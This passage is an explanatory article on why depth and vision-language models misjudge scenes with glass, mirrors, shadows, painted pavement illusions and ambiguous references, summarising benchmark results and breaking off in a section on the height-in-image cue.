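# How vision models misread scenes: layered depth, reflections, shadows and instructions tied to the wrong object

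## What a vision system has to infer from an image

Computer vision is the branch of computing that recovers information about the world from images. A digital image records only brightness and colour on a flat grid of pixels. A vision system has to infer the surfaces, distances, direction of the light and boundaries between objects. When a person gives an instruction in words, the system also has to work out which object the words refer to.

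A single room can make all of these inferences difficult. Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch the cup beside the lamp. The room has a glass door with a garden table behind it, a large wall mirror, a second cup on a shelf, and a low sun shining in from one side. At the door, light from the glass and light from the table reach the same pixels. The mirror shows another lamp and cup, but these are reflections that the robot can't reach. The real cup casts a long shadow across the tabletop, which the robot could mistake for a stain or a gap. A robot that gets every distance right can still go to the shelf if it attaches "beside the lamp" to the wrong cup.

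### Depth models, vision-language models and robot policies

Such a mistake looks different depending on what the system outputs. A monocular depth model takes a single image and outputs a depth map, which gives the estimated distance to whatever is visible at each pixel. Some models give this distance in metres, while others give only relative depth, which shows that the cup is in front of the wall but not how far to reach for it.

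A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, sometimes with points or boxes in image coordinates. It may describe a cup as left of a lamp without giving a distance. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot movements, such as small changes in the position of a gripper. Since a VLA need not output a depth map or a sentence first, an observer may not learn that it has misread the scene until the arm goes to the wrong place.

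### Why one image fits many scenes

The simplest model of a camera is a dark box with a pinhole, which lets exactly one ray of light through to each point of the image. The textbook chapter *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective* derives from this where a point in the world lands in the picture. Put the pinhole at the origin and let Z measure depth straight ahead of the camera. A point at height Y and depth Z forms a triangle with the pinhole. Its image, at height y′ on a plane at distance f (the focal length), forms a smaller triangle of the same shape, so y′/f = Y/Z. The same holds sideways, which gives the projection formula:

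x′ = fX / Z  and  y′ = fY / Z

Dividing by Z makes distant things look small, so doubling an object's depth halves the height and width of its image. The division also loses the depth, because the point (2X, 2Y, 2Z) projects to the same place in the image as (X, Y, Z), as does every other point along that ray from the camera.

An object of height H that faces the camera has height h = fH/Z in the image, where f is the focal length and Z is the depth. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two ambiguities in this expression: a greater depth can be offset by a larger object or by a longer focal length. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10 cm cup at 1 m is 100 pixels tall. So is a 20 cm vase at 2 m, or the same cup at 2 m through a lens with twice the focal length. Film-makers use the ambiguity between size and depth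 when they place one actor far behind another to make him look like a hobbit. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) points out that line drawings are ambiguous too, since any flat drawing is consistent with infinitely many solid shapes.

To calculate an object's distance in metres from one image, a system needs the object's size in the image, its real size and the camera's focal length, as *Metric3Dv2* (2024) explains for depth models. The image supplies only the size in pixels. Robot builders usually know their camera's focal length, so *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) gives it to the network as an explicit input. The system has to learn real sizes from experience with objects such as cups, chairs and doors.

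When nobody supplies the focal length, a network can only assume the one typical of its training images. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available VLM, to place three-dimensional boxes around objects in photographs of indoor rooms. They then shrank the test photographs to 80% and padded or cropped them. Scaling an image by a factor s also scales its effective focal length by s, so a model that still assumes the old value should estimate the depth of an object at distance Z as Z/s. At 80%, a chair 2 m away should come out at 2.5 m. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, fell from 45.7 to 24.3. Enlarging the images by 20% instead lowered it to 31.6. Lower resolution may explain part of the first drop but not the second, and the predicted boxes moved systematically, in a way that fits the formula.

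Depth cues, the features of a flat image that carry information about distance, narrow down the possible scenes. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) lists six that people use. An object that partly hides another is nearer (occlusion). Parallel lines appear to converge with distance (perspective), and the texture of a surface looks denser farther away. The apparent size of a familiar object indicates its distance. Shadows help to place objects, and so does height in the image, since things on the ground appear closer to the horizon as they recede. Each cue relies on an assumption about the scene and can mislead when that assumption is false. A toy car can look like a real car farther away, and a texture printed more densely at one end can look like a receding surface.

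### Glass: two surfaces on one line of sight

The projection formula assumes that each ray ends at one surface, which is false at the glass door. If the pane is 3 m from the camera and the garden table is 7 m away, a ray through the door meets both, and both depths are correct. A scene like this is a layered scene.

The number of layers depends on how one counts. *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (Wen, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) starts a new layer at every change of physical medium along the ray, such as from air to glass or from air to water. The front and back faces of a window pane are then layers one and two, and the table behind it is layer three. In the paper's example of a pot with a glass lid, the inside of the pot is layer three for the same reason. *One Scene, Two Depths* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses only two layers, the transparent foreground and the visible background.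 This loses little for a thin pane, because its two faces are millimetres apart.

A glass door lets through light from the table behind it, whereas an opaque door blocks that light and leaves no system able to recover the table from the image. Each surface along a ray through the glass adds to the pixel's brightness, as *SeeGroup* (2026) notes in its definition of the task, so the image may well hold evidence for both depths. But a standard depth map stores only one number per pixel, and averaging the two depths would be worse than choosing either, because there is nothing at the average distance of 5 m.

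The correct depth depends on the task. A robot about to drive forward needs the 3 m distance to the glass, while a robot taking a biscuit out of a glass jar needs the distance to the biscuit. Training data doesn't settle which depth is correct, because different sources of depth labels disagree at glass. Xu and colleagues note that ultrasound tends to measure the distance to the pane, whereas LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, may pass through the pane or miss it. In computer-generated training images, the depth depends on the rendering software's rule for ending a ray. A network trained on a mixture of these sources learns a convention about which surface to report. "7 m" at the glass door is therefore a legitimate reading of the image, though a dangerous one for a robot about to drive through. Anyone who counts it as an error has to specify which surface the task requires.

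### Mirrors: a visible object where there is none

A flat mirror forms an upright image the same size as the object (OpenStax, *Images Formed by Plane Mirrors*). The image appears as far behind the mirror as the object is in front of it. It is called virtual because the light never reaches that place, and only the backward extensions of the reflected rays meet there (Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia, *mirror*, 2024).

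Suppose a camera faces a wall mirror squarely from 2 m away, and a lamp stands 1.5 m in front of the mirror, just far enough to one side not to hide its own reflection. The lamp is then 0.5 m in front of the camera. Its reflection appears 1.5 m behind the mirror, which is 3.5 m from the camera, but the only solid surface in that direction is the mirror, at 2 m. With the same focal length of 1,000 pixels, a lamp 40 cm tall is 800 pixels tall in the image, and its reflection is about 114 pixels tall. A real lamp of the same size, seen 3.5 m away through an opening in the wall, would also be about 114 pixels tall.

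This is why a reflection is hard to tell from real space. Inside the mirror's outline, the projection is the same as that of an ordinary room. Most of the evidence that it is a reflection lies elsewhere, such as in the frame or in the match between every object in the "next room" and one in this room. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) excluded images completely filled by reflections from their collection of mirror photographs, because even human annotators could not have told the virtual world from the real one.

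A depth sensor may not help, because, as Yin and colleagues note, it measures the path light takes via the mirror. In the example, the light travels 2 m between the sensor and the glass and another 1.5 m between the glass and the lamp, so the sensor reads 3.5 m. That matches the distance the image suggests, but a robot heading that way would reach the mirror after 2 m.

Reflections can still provide useful information. A system that knows where the mirror is can map the reflected point back across the mirror's plane and locate the real lamp 1.5 m in front of the glass. Drivers do something similar when they use a convex mirror at a blind exit. A reflection can also show the back of an object that the camera sees only from the front.

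### Shadows: length, direction and owner

On level ground, an object's shadow has length L = h / tan α, where h is the object's height and α is the angle of the light above the horizon. PLANETCALC's *Shadow length*, an online calculator, applies this formula to the sun. When the sun is at 30 degrees, a person 1.8 m tall casts a shadow of 1.8 / tan 30° = 3.1 m. The shadow is 1.0 m long at 60 degrees and over 10 m at 10 degrees. In the robot's room, with the sun at 15 degrees, the 10 cm cup casts a shadow 37 cm long.

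A shadow points away from the light, so when the sun is in the west, shadows fall to the east. Because the sun is far away, the shadows of upright posts on flat ground run parallel, while the shadows of posts around a nearby lamp fan out. Even parallel shadows may converge in a photograph, as railway tracks do, so a system has to account for perspective before comparing their angles.

Shadows help show where objects are. If a cup's shadow meets its base, the cup is probably standing on the table, while a gap between them suggests that the cup is above the table. To use this, a system has to know which shadow belongs to which object. Danier and colleagues test this by giving a system the outlines of an object and a shadow in the same photograph and having it decide whether they go together.

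The system first has to recognise that a dark patch is a shadow. The textbook *Computer Vision* (2000) distinguishes a mark, where the surface material changes, from a shadow, where the light reaching the surface changes. Both can produce the same pixel value. A surface that reflects 80% of the light and receives a quarter of full illumination sends back 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 of full illumination, the same as a dark stain that reflects 20% in full sun. The patch's shape, the softness of its edge and the presence of something that could have cast it help distinguish the two, but all of these depend on the rest of the scene.

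### Grounding and binding

Once the robot has recovered the room correctly, it still has to connect the room to the sentence. Grounding means finding the image region or object that a phrase refers to. Here the phrase is "the cup beside the lamp", a referring expression, which is a phrase meant to pick out one object. The cup on the shelf is a distractor, an object that resembles the target but does not fit the whole description. A robot that reacts only to the word "cup" would do well in every room with a single cup, but in this room it has to guess. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut because it gives right answers on the usual data without using the information being tested.

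The cup reflected in the mirror also stands beside a lamp, so a box around it fits the words. That is a defensible description of the image, but a gripper can't use the box as a target.

Binding is the narrower problem of knowing which features belong to which object, and researchers studying human vision posed it long before VLMs existed. If a table holds a red cup and a blue bowl, a system can correctly detect "red", "blue", "cup" and "bowl", but the same list also describes a blue cup and a red bowl. In a binding error, the system detects each part but attaches a feature to the wrong object. It can also attach relations and names to the wrong object, as when the robot finds both cups and the lamp but treats the cup on the shelf as the one beside the lamp.

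*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of binding. It describes a scene by a list F of its features and a list O of its objects, where each object is a combination of features. Anyone who knows O can work out F, but not the other way round. If Z is a network's internal representation of the scene, its binding information is the mutual information I(O; Z), the number of bits by which Z reduces the uncertainty about which objects are present. Suppose a table holds either a red cup and a blue bowl or a blue cup and a red bowl, with equal probability. The uncertainty is then one bit. A representation that contains only the four features removes none of it, since the features are the same in both cases, while one that also records which colour belongs to the cup removes all of it. Huang and colleagues also compute a version that subtracts I(F; Z),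 to exclude information about the features alone.

### How to read the scores

The true depth of every layer is hard to measure when one of them is glass, because the light from most depth sensors passes through it. People can still reliably judge which of two points is nearer, so Wen and colleagues asked for the order of points instead of their distances in metres. Pairwise depth-order accuracy is the share of point pairs that a model puts in the right order. Random answers score 50%. Some benchmarks also use triplets and quadruplets, for which a random order is right 1 time in 6 and 1 time in 24, so 50% on quadruplets is much better than 50% on pairs.

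In a layered scene, a glass screen may have its left edge nearer to the camera while a shelf behind it has its right end nearer. For two points on the screen, the depth order on the glass is then the reverse of the order on the shelf, and a single depth map can match only one of them. Xu and colleagues therefore score each layer separately. On such reversed pairs the two accuracies add up to 100%, so a model that scores 20% for the glass scores 80% for the background. Its glass score is well below chance because its depth map fairly consistently matches the background, not because it fails to pick up depth.

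The usual score for grounding is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the correct box share, divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33. Many tests count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so a box shifted by 33 pixels still just passes. That is lenient if a gripper has to close on the handle. Researchers also use IoU to check the people who draw the labels. Yin and colleagues had a second annotator redo a fifth of each batch without seeing the original outlines, and sent the batch back if the average overlap was below 85%.

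The chance level and the human baseline make an accuracy percentage meaningful. The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions with balanced answers and 25% for questions with four options. If 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always outputs "yes" scores 70% regardless of the image. The human baseline is what people score on the same items, and a low one usually means the questions are ambiguous. Neither reference point accounts for how the question is presented. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing how the object in question was marked, for instance with a drawn box or with coordinates in the text, changed a model's accuracy by up to 17.5%.

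### What each kind of evidence can show

An annotated benchmark, a set of images with agreed answers, measures how often a model goes wrong on images of that sort. It is weak evidence of the cause, since photographs with mirrors also differ from photographs without them in clutter, lighting and much else. Controlled experiments identify causes more reliably by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did when they resized their test photographs. But these experiments are often less realistic, and an error rate on deliberately misleading images is a poor guide to the rate in an ordinary kitchen.

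Some studies test what information a network's internal features contain. Danier and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the frozen features of 20 vision models to see whether those features were enough to solve tasks such as matching shadows to objects. A successful probe shows that the features contain the information, but not that the model's answers depend on it. Huang and colleagues found that the single vector that some vision networks use to summarise an image held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of local features held almost all of it. A wrong answer about the red cup therefore doesn't prove that the network failed to register which object was red.

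Perturbation tests alter an image without changing the correct answer, for example by shifting it a few pixels, and count how often the model's answer changes. They measure only stability, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would still get a perfect score.

Robot tests are the most direct way to learn whether a misreading leads to a wrong movement. They are also slow, so the number of trials is often small, and a failed grasp may be due to motor control rather than vision. Physical attacks, in which researchers deliberately place a mirror or cast a shadow, show that a failure is possible in the real world and that someone could cause it, but not how often it would happen by accident. Reports from deployed vehicles and delivery robots come closest to measuring that frequency, but few include the sensor records that would identify the cause, and hardly any give the number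 of uneventful trips per collision.

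## Depth benchmarks with glass, mirrors and painted illusions

To score a depth model, researchers need to know the true depths in the scene. A laser scanner or another depth sensor can measure them for an opaque wall. Those sensors fail on glass and mirrors, so researchers building a benchmark with these materials need another way to locate the surfaces.

### Labelling depth where sensors fail

*SeeGroup* describes one method, in which researchers give a transparent object a matt coating, measure it with an ordinary sensor and use the result as the label for photographs of the uncoated object. This takes a lot of manual work. Wen and colleagues mention two alternatives with narrower uses. Researchers can stick opaque patches to a glass wall to get a few reliable measurements, then interpolate the rest because the wall is flat. They can also fit a ready-made 3D scan of an object to its photograph,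 but only if the object is small enough to scan.

All of these methods label a single surface. Coating a glass door gives it a clear depth of 3 m but hides the garden table behind it. To capture both surfaces, Wen and colleagues labelled images by hand. They drew lines along surfaces on which depth steadily increases, placed further points in front of or behind each line, and gave every line and point the number of its layer. They did this themselves because they doubted that crowd workers could label something as unfamiliar as layered depth precisely. To check their accuracy, they labelled 30 computer-generated images with known depths, and their labels were right in 98% of cases.

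Rendering gives depth in metres for every layer. Wen and colleagues modified Blender, a 3D graphics program, so that it follows each ray through the scene and records the depth wherever the ray strikes a surface and passes through. They turned reflections off while recording, since a reflected ray would have added the depth of some other object to the label. Their generator builds indoor rooms and turns random parts of the objects into glass. It produced 15,300 images, 14,800 of them for training. *SeeGroup* reports that the labels are often noisy at the edges of transparent objects.

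### Ordering points on and behind glass

The hand-labelled photographs form LayeredDepth, a benchmark of 1,500 real images of glass, plastic, liquid and ice. Its 5,406 lines and 38,392 points yield 10.2 million tuples, which are pairs, triplets or quadruplets of points that a model has to put in order of distance. Each point has a layer number. For the glass door, a quadruplet might be the door's near and far edges on layer one, and the table and a hedge on layer three. The model's answer counts as correct only if all four points are in the right order.

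Ordinary depth models output one depth per pixel, so Wen and colleagues scored ten of them only on layer one, the frontmost surface. Depth Pro put 87.39% of pairs and 69.46% of quadruplets in the right order, and Depth Anything V2 scored 85.34% and 70.43%. The weakest model on pairs, ZoeDepth, scored 74.25% and 52.73%. These scores are far above chance, but the models often failed on clean glass, where many of their depth maps were blurry and mixed the depths of several layers.

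Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Metric3D V2, one of the weaker models on quadruplets, on their synthetic rendered rooms. Its quadruplet accuracy on the real photographs rose from 55.14% to 75.20%, and its pair accuracy from 80.31% to 89.53%, which put it ahead of all ten original models. Rendered glass is evidently close enough to real glass for a model to learn from it. But the training labels contained only the front layer, which is also the layer the test counts. The model may have become better at detecting glass, or it may have learned to report glass it could already detect, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

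Wen and colleagues also trained three simple networks to output every layer, using only synthetic images. Across all layers, these networks ordered about 70% of pairs and 27% of quadruplets correctly. The designs scored almost the same overall but differed on the deepest surfaces. On layer seven, a network that is also given the layer number ordered 77.64% of quadruplets correctly, compared with 45.79% for one that outputs all the maps at once. Wen and colleagues suggest that the main task at such depths is to see through whatever is in front, and that the layer number is an effective way to prompt for this.

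### Dividing surfaces among depth maps

A network that outputs several depth maps needs a rule for assigning surfaces to maps. One option is to order them by depth, with the nearest surface at each pixel in map one, the next in map two, and so on. This works for a window in front of a garden, but it can split a single object between maps when two panes of glass partly overlap. Suppose the left pane is 2 m away and the right pane 3 m away. Map one then contains the whole left pane and the uncovered part of the right pane, with a jump from 2 m to 3 m where the left pane ends. The strip of the right pane behind the left one goes into map two, although a person would see the right pane as one object.

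*SeeGroup* removes the rule. Its network may put the left pane in one map and the right pane in another, in whichever order it likes, and the depths are sorted only afterwards for scoring. To allow this, the training loss must not depend on the order. For each pixel, every map i supplies a depth dᵢ and a width bᵢ, which expresses uncertainty. Together they define a peak along the depth axis:

Lᵢ(x) = (1 / 2bᵢ) · exp(−|x − dᵢ| / bᵢ)

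At each depth x, the combined curve is as high as the tallest peak there, Λ(x) = max Lᵢ(x). The main part of the loss is −Σ log Λ(d), summed over the pixel's true depths d. The true depths at the glass door are 3 m and 7 m. A network that puts 7 m in map one and 3 m in map two has the same loss as one that does the opposite, because the maximum doesn't depend on the order of the maps. A loss tied to depth order would count a 4 m error in each map. Another term penalises peaks with no true surface nearby, since the network could otherwise add surfaces without increasing the loss.

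On LayeredDepth, SeeGroup ordered 70.09% of quadruplets correctly over all layers, compared with 61.34% for a network with one output per layer built on the same Depth Anything V2 features. On pairs, the two were nearly equal, at 82.62% and 82.56%. This may be because a patchy depth map still gets most pairs right but fails more often when four points have to be in order.

The two networks differ in more than grouping, so *SeeGroup* also runs a narrower comparison with a smaller network on the benchmark's validation images. That network scored 52.68% on quadruplets with a fixed depth order and 69.03% with free grouping. Pretraining made a bigger difference than grouping. The design with one output per layer scored 25.32% with Wen and colleagues' older network trained from scratch, and 61.34% with Depth Anything V2 features.

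SeeGroup still makes errors, such as splitting the back of a glass bottle into two surfaces. Its quadruplet accuracy falls with depth, from 72.73% on layer one to 60.21% on layer five.

### Which layer a model reports

LayeredDepth counts an ordinary model as wrong when it reports the depth of the table instead of the glass door. Xu and colleagues built the MD-3k benchmark to measure how often models do this. It has 3,161 photographs containing glass, each with one pair of points. Annotators recorded which point is nearer on the glass and which is nearer on the background. The order is the same on both layers in 1,783 images and reversed in the other 1,378.

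Every model got at least 93% right on the pairs with the same order, so photographs of glass are not especially hard. The reversed pairs show which layer a model reports. The table gives the results for seven models next to their front-layer scores from Wen and colleagues. For models that come in several sizes, it shows the large version.

| Model | MD-3k, reversed pairs: matches glass | MD-3k, reversed pairs: matches background | LayeredDepth: front-layer pairs correct |
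|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 67.6% | 32.4% | 87.4% |
| Depth Anything V2 | 65.3% | 34.7% | 85.3% |
| Marigold | 39.6% | 60.4% | 82.6% |
| GeoWizard | 32.3% | 67.7% | 81.4% |
| UniDepth V2 | 27.3% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| ZoeDepth | 12.0% | 88.0% | 74.3% |
| Depth Anything V1 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 78.0% |

The first version of Depth Anything almost always predicts the depth of the background, whereas Depth Anything V2 predicts the depth of the glass about two times in three. Training data strongly affects which of the two a model predicts. Depth Anything V2 also comes in indoor and outdoor versions with the same architecture. The large indoor version matched the glass on 69.6% of reversed pairs, and the large outdoor version on 36.2%.

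The four models that match the glass most often on MD-3k are also the top four on LayeredDepth, in the same order. Seven models are too few to establish a link, but the overlap suggests that a front-layer ranking partly measures which surface a model has learned to report.

### Getting the other layer out of the same model

Xu and colleagues then tested whether they could get a model that estimates the depth of one layer to estimate the depth of the other without retraining it. Their method, Laplacian Visual Prompting, passes each image through a Laplacian filter, which replaces every pixel with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times its own value. In an evenly coloured area, the result is zero. If a pixel and three of its neighbours have the value 100 and the fourth neighbour has 160, the result is 60. The filtered image consists mostly of edges and fine texture. They rescaled this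 image to the normal range of pixel values and gave it to the same model as if it were a photograph.

For the large Depth Anything V2, the share of reversed pairs that matched the glass fell from 65.3% to 15.9%, and the other 84.1% matched the background. For DPT, an older model, the share matching the glass rose from 10.2% to 55.2%. UniDepth V2 hardly changed. Other filters that emphasise edges gave similar results, but a blurred copy of the image almost never revealed a second layer. Fine detail evidently matters, though Xu and colleagues leave open why only some models respond to it.

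The two depth maps were scored together, and a pair counted as correct only if one map had the right order for the glass and the other the right order for the background. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 75.5%, while a model that submits the same map twice can reach at most 56.4%.

To see where that ceiling comes from, suppose a benchmark has ten pairs, six with the same order on both layers and four with reversed orders. A model produces a perfect map of the glass and submits it for both layers. The map gets the background order right on the six matching pairs but wrong on the four reversed ones. Since a pair counts only if both layers are right, the model scores 6 out of 10. Submitting a perfect map of the background twice gives the same result. In MD-3k, 1,783 of the 3,161 pairs (56.4%) have the same order on both layers.

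The gain over the ceiling comes entirely from the reversed pairs, where the two maps were jointly correct 52.2% of the time. A duplicated map scores zero on these pairs, but two random maps would score 25%, which is the more informative comparison. On a reversed pair, each map matches exactly one layer. The ordinary map matched the glass on 65.3% of these pairs, and the filtered map matched the background on 84.1%. By subtraction, both maps matched the background on 31.9% and both matched the glass on 13.1%. The ordinary map matched the background and the filtered map the glass on only 2.8%. So when this model misses the glass in the ordinary photograph, filtering rarely recovers it, and that is when a moving robot most needs help. DPT did better here, as filtering brought out the glass on 46.4% of reversed pairs.

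Xu and colleagues used the benchmark's labels to decide, once for each model, which map counts as the glass. A robot has no such labels, so it would need another way to tell the maps apart. If it can locate the glass, a simpler method works about as well. Xu and colleagues took a background map from the first Depth Anything and estimated the pane's depth by interpolating from its edges. This scored 75.8% with an automatically detected outline of the glass and 82.5% with a perfect outline.

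The claims for the method have become more modest. *Towards Ambiguity-Free Spatial Foundation Model* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account with the same main scores, described the second map as hidden knowledge that the filter unlocks. The 2026 paper treats the filter as a diagnostic tool and warns against relying on it to extract layers. For example, the filter can fail on textured transparent surfaces, where the pane's detail is hard to separate from the background's.

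### Two cameras or one

A robot with two cameras can measure depth instead of inferring it from experience. A stereo system finds the same point in the left and right images and calculates its depth Z from the disparity, the sideways shift between the point's two positions. If the cameras have focal length f and are a distance B apart, the disparity is fB/Z. For a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 10 cm apart, a point 2 m away has a disparity of 50 pixels and a point 3.5 m away has one of about 29.

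The calculation assumes that both cameras see the same point on a surface. In the wall mirror, both cameras see the reflected lamp, so the disparity gives 3.5 m instead of 2 m. With clean glass, the most visible texture usually belongs to the background, so the match gives the distance to the background.

The NTIRE 2025 challenge tested both kinds of system on depth estimation for transparent and mirror surfaces. It used 12-megapixel photographs from Booster, an indoor dataset whose makers painted such surfaces to obtain their true depth. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images* (Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for transparent and mirror pixels separately from all others. In the stereo track, the entry that scored best on transparent and mirror pixels had disparity errors of more than 2 pixels on 42.47% of them, compared with 22.54% of other pixels. The entry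 with the best overall score had a wider gap, with 52.30% compared with 13.64%.

The single-image track used a different measure, the share of pixels whose depth is within 5% of the truth after fitting each map's overall scale and offset to the true depths. Its percentages are therefore not comparable with the stereo track's, but each entry's accuracy on transparent and mirror pixels can be compared with its accuracy on other pixels. ZoeDepth, the baseline, got 45.21% of transparent and mirror pixels right and 60.23% of the others. An unmodified Marigold did about equally well on both, with 62.66% and 62.70%. The winning entry did better on transparent and mirror pixels, with 87.67% against 82.13% on the others, and so did the next two entries.

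Those three teams had all prepared specifically for glass and mirrors. The winner trained Depth Anything V2 further on collections of transparent and reflective objects. To obtain some of the labels, the team used image editing in place of the coat of paint, masking or painting over the difficult surfaces digitally and running depth models on the altered images. When making its predictions, another team similarly located the glass or mirror, filled in the region with a plainer appearance and passed the result to Depth Pro.

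This is good evidence that single-image models can learn to report the front surface. It is less clear how well this carries over to new places, because the single-image test has 159 photographs of only 18 scenes, and at least two of the three teams had trained on other Booster scenes. Even so, the sample results show entries making errors on mirrors and water.

### Flat pictures read as solid

Pavement art creates the opposite problem to glass, because there is only one surface and the image suggests depth that isn't there. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of such illusions, including chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements. About 80% are outdoors, and 40% lie on walkways. They outlined each illusion by hand, leaving out any real people or objects standing on it, and made four crops of every photograph to test whether a model needs the surroundings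 to recognise the surface as flat.

They had no measured depths, but they knew that the outlined surfaces were flat or only gently curved, so any sharp bump or hole in the depth map had to be an error. They looked for these errors using second differences. For three neighbouring depths a, b and c, the second difference is a − 2b + c. An even slope with depths of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 m gives zero. If the model mistakes a painted hole for a real one and estimates the last depth as 3.0 m, the second difference is 0.8 m.

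Nguyen and colleagues compute two scores from the second differences in depth, and lower is better for both. The Deviation Composite Score (DCS) measures false relief. For each illusion, they rescale the depths inside the outline to a common range, then add up the largest 10% of the second differences, once for the full photograph and once for the crop. The two sums are the coordinates of a point. DCS is the average distance of these points from the origin plus the distance of their average point from the origin. The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) uses average second differences instead of sums and measures how much they change between the full photograph and the crop.

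DCS has no natural unit, so Nguyen and colleagues edited the illusions out of the images as a control. The edited images scored about 54 and the illusions about 861. Every model they tested scored far above the control. The small version of the first Depth Anything scored lowest, at 459.8, and the large Depth Anything V2 scored 994.6. The newer version was therefore worse on painted illusions, although it is better on glass. Sharper output might explain part of the difference, because a blurry depth map has smaller second differences whether or not it is accurate.

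To correct the error, Nguyen and colleagues trained a modified copy of Depth Anything V2 against the original, a method known as self-distillation. They added new weights equal to about 1.2% of the model's size and left the rest unchanged. Inside the outlines, the training penalised second differences and pulled the depths towards simple surfaces fitted to the area just around the illusion. Outside them, the copy had to reproduce the original's depths. They trained it on 421 scenes and kept 47 for testing. DCS fell from 994.6 to 58.64, close to the control level, and CCS fell by 87%.

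A large drop in DCS was expected because the training penalised the same quantity that DCS measures, and it could even be a bad sign. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the model's whole encoder instead, DCS fell further, to 27.85, but accuracy on a test of ordinary point pairs dropped to 58.51%, not much better than guessing. The self-distilled model still scored 96.08% on that test. It also improved on a separate set of illusions with measured depths, where its average error fell from 5.81 to 1.75 pixels of disparity. A model that has learned to flatten painted holes might flatten some real ones too, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it at real potholes, kerbs and speed bumps.

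The separate set comes from the 3D Visual Illusion dataset, which Yao and colleagues published in 2025. It has about 3,000 scenes and 200,000 images, and they concluded that illusions mislead stereo methods as well as single-image ones. That holds for mirrors, for the reason given above, but much less for flat pictures. With a hole painted on pavement, stereo methods match the paint between the two images, and its disparity gives the true distance to the pavement. On the dataset's real test images, Nguyen and colleagues list an average error of 1.62 pixels for RAFT-Stereo, a standard stereo method with no special training for illusions. More views don't help much if a network relies on what scenes usually look like. VGGT, which estimates 3D structure from several views, had an error of 6.16 pixels, slightly worse than Depth Anything V2 with one image.

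### Is the far layer a wrong answer?

One can object that a model reporting the garden table at 7 m gave a valid answer to an ambiguous question and should not lose marks for it.

Wen and colleagues' rendered images make it possible to estimate how much of the error this explains, because the depth of every layer is known. They counted a pixel as correct if the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. With its overall scale fitted to the true depths, Depth Pro was correct on 73% of transparent pixels when only the front layer counted. This rose to 88% when a match to any layer counted, about the same as for all pixels in the images. More than half of its apparent errors at glass could therefore be correct depths for another surface. Depth Anything V2 rose from 55% to 73%, still well below its 83% for all pixels. These gains are upper limits on the error explained this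 way, since a poor guess is more likely to fall near one of several depths than near a single one.

Accepting any layer at each pixel is also too generous because a depth map could switch between the door and the garden from one pixel to the next and still get full marks, though nothing in the scene has that shape. Wen and colleagues observed such fluctuation in existing models, and Xu and colleagues' results show a similar inconsistency between images. The first Depth Anything matched the background on 95% of reversed pairs, so an engineer could treat it as a model that reports what is behind glass and add another sensor to detect the panes. Depth Anything V2 matched the glass on 65% and the background on 35%, and its output doesn't indicate which one it has reported. The objection is therefore a fair defence of the first model but a weaker defence of V2.

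The errors persist even when the question is precise. SeeGroup has to assign a depth to every layer, and it still gets more than a quarter of front-layer quadruplets wrong. Zama Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that depth is ambiguous at glass and mirrors, but they also argue that the task can determine which surface counts. Pavement art has no such ambiguity, because each line of sight meets only the pavement.

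## Experiments that set one depth cue against another

A painted hole misleads a depth model because the paint imitates several depth cues at once. Ordinary photographs also combine several cues. The nearer of two chairs usually looks larger, sits lower in the image and hides part of the other, so a correct answer doesn't show which cue the model used. Researchers therefore build or select images in which one cue points to the wrong answer, called cue conflicts. Most of these experiments test VLMs, and the cue they test most often is an object's height in the image.

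### Why farther objects usually appear higher

Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, derive the height cue from the projection formula. Suppose a level camera is at height C above a flat floor. A point on the floor at depth Z is a distance C below the camera, so in the image it lies this far below the horizon:

v = fC / Z

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.2 m above the floor, a point on the floor 2 m away is 600 pixels below the horizon and one 4 m away is 300 pixels below it, so the farther point is higher in the image.

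For a point at height y above the floor, the formula becomes v = f(C − y) / Z, and the rule can fail. A vase on a shelf 0.9 m high and 2 m away is 1,000 × 0.3 / 2 = 150 pixels below the horizon, so it appears higher in the image than the floor at 4 m, although it is half as far away. The rule is reversed for points on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 2.4 m high, a lamp on it 2 m away is 600 pixels above the horizon and one 4 m away is 300 pixels above it, so the farther lamp appears lower.

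Even two objects on the floor can break the rule if a test compares their centres, as most of these tests do. The centre of a floor lamp 1.8 m tall and 2 m away is 150 pixels below the horizon, while the centre of a footstool 0.4 m tall and 4 m away is 250 pixels below it. The lamp therefore counts as higher in the image, even though it is nearer.

### Counter examples in photographs and in a tunnel

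Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in two existing benchmarks by whether the height rule gives the right answer. A question is consistent if the centre of the farther object is higher in the image and counter if it is lower. They set aside questions where the centres differ by less than 5% of the image height. In EmbSpatial-Bench, which covers indoor scenes, 80.9% of the depth questions are consistent and 10.7% are counter. In CV-Bench, the shares are 60.5% and 10.8%, so a model could do well on both benchmarks by using height alone.

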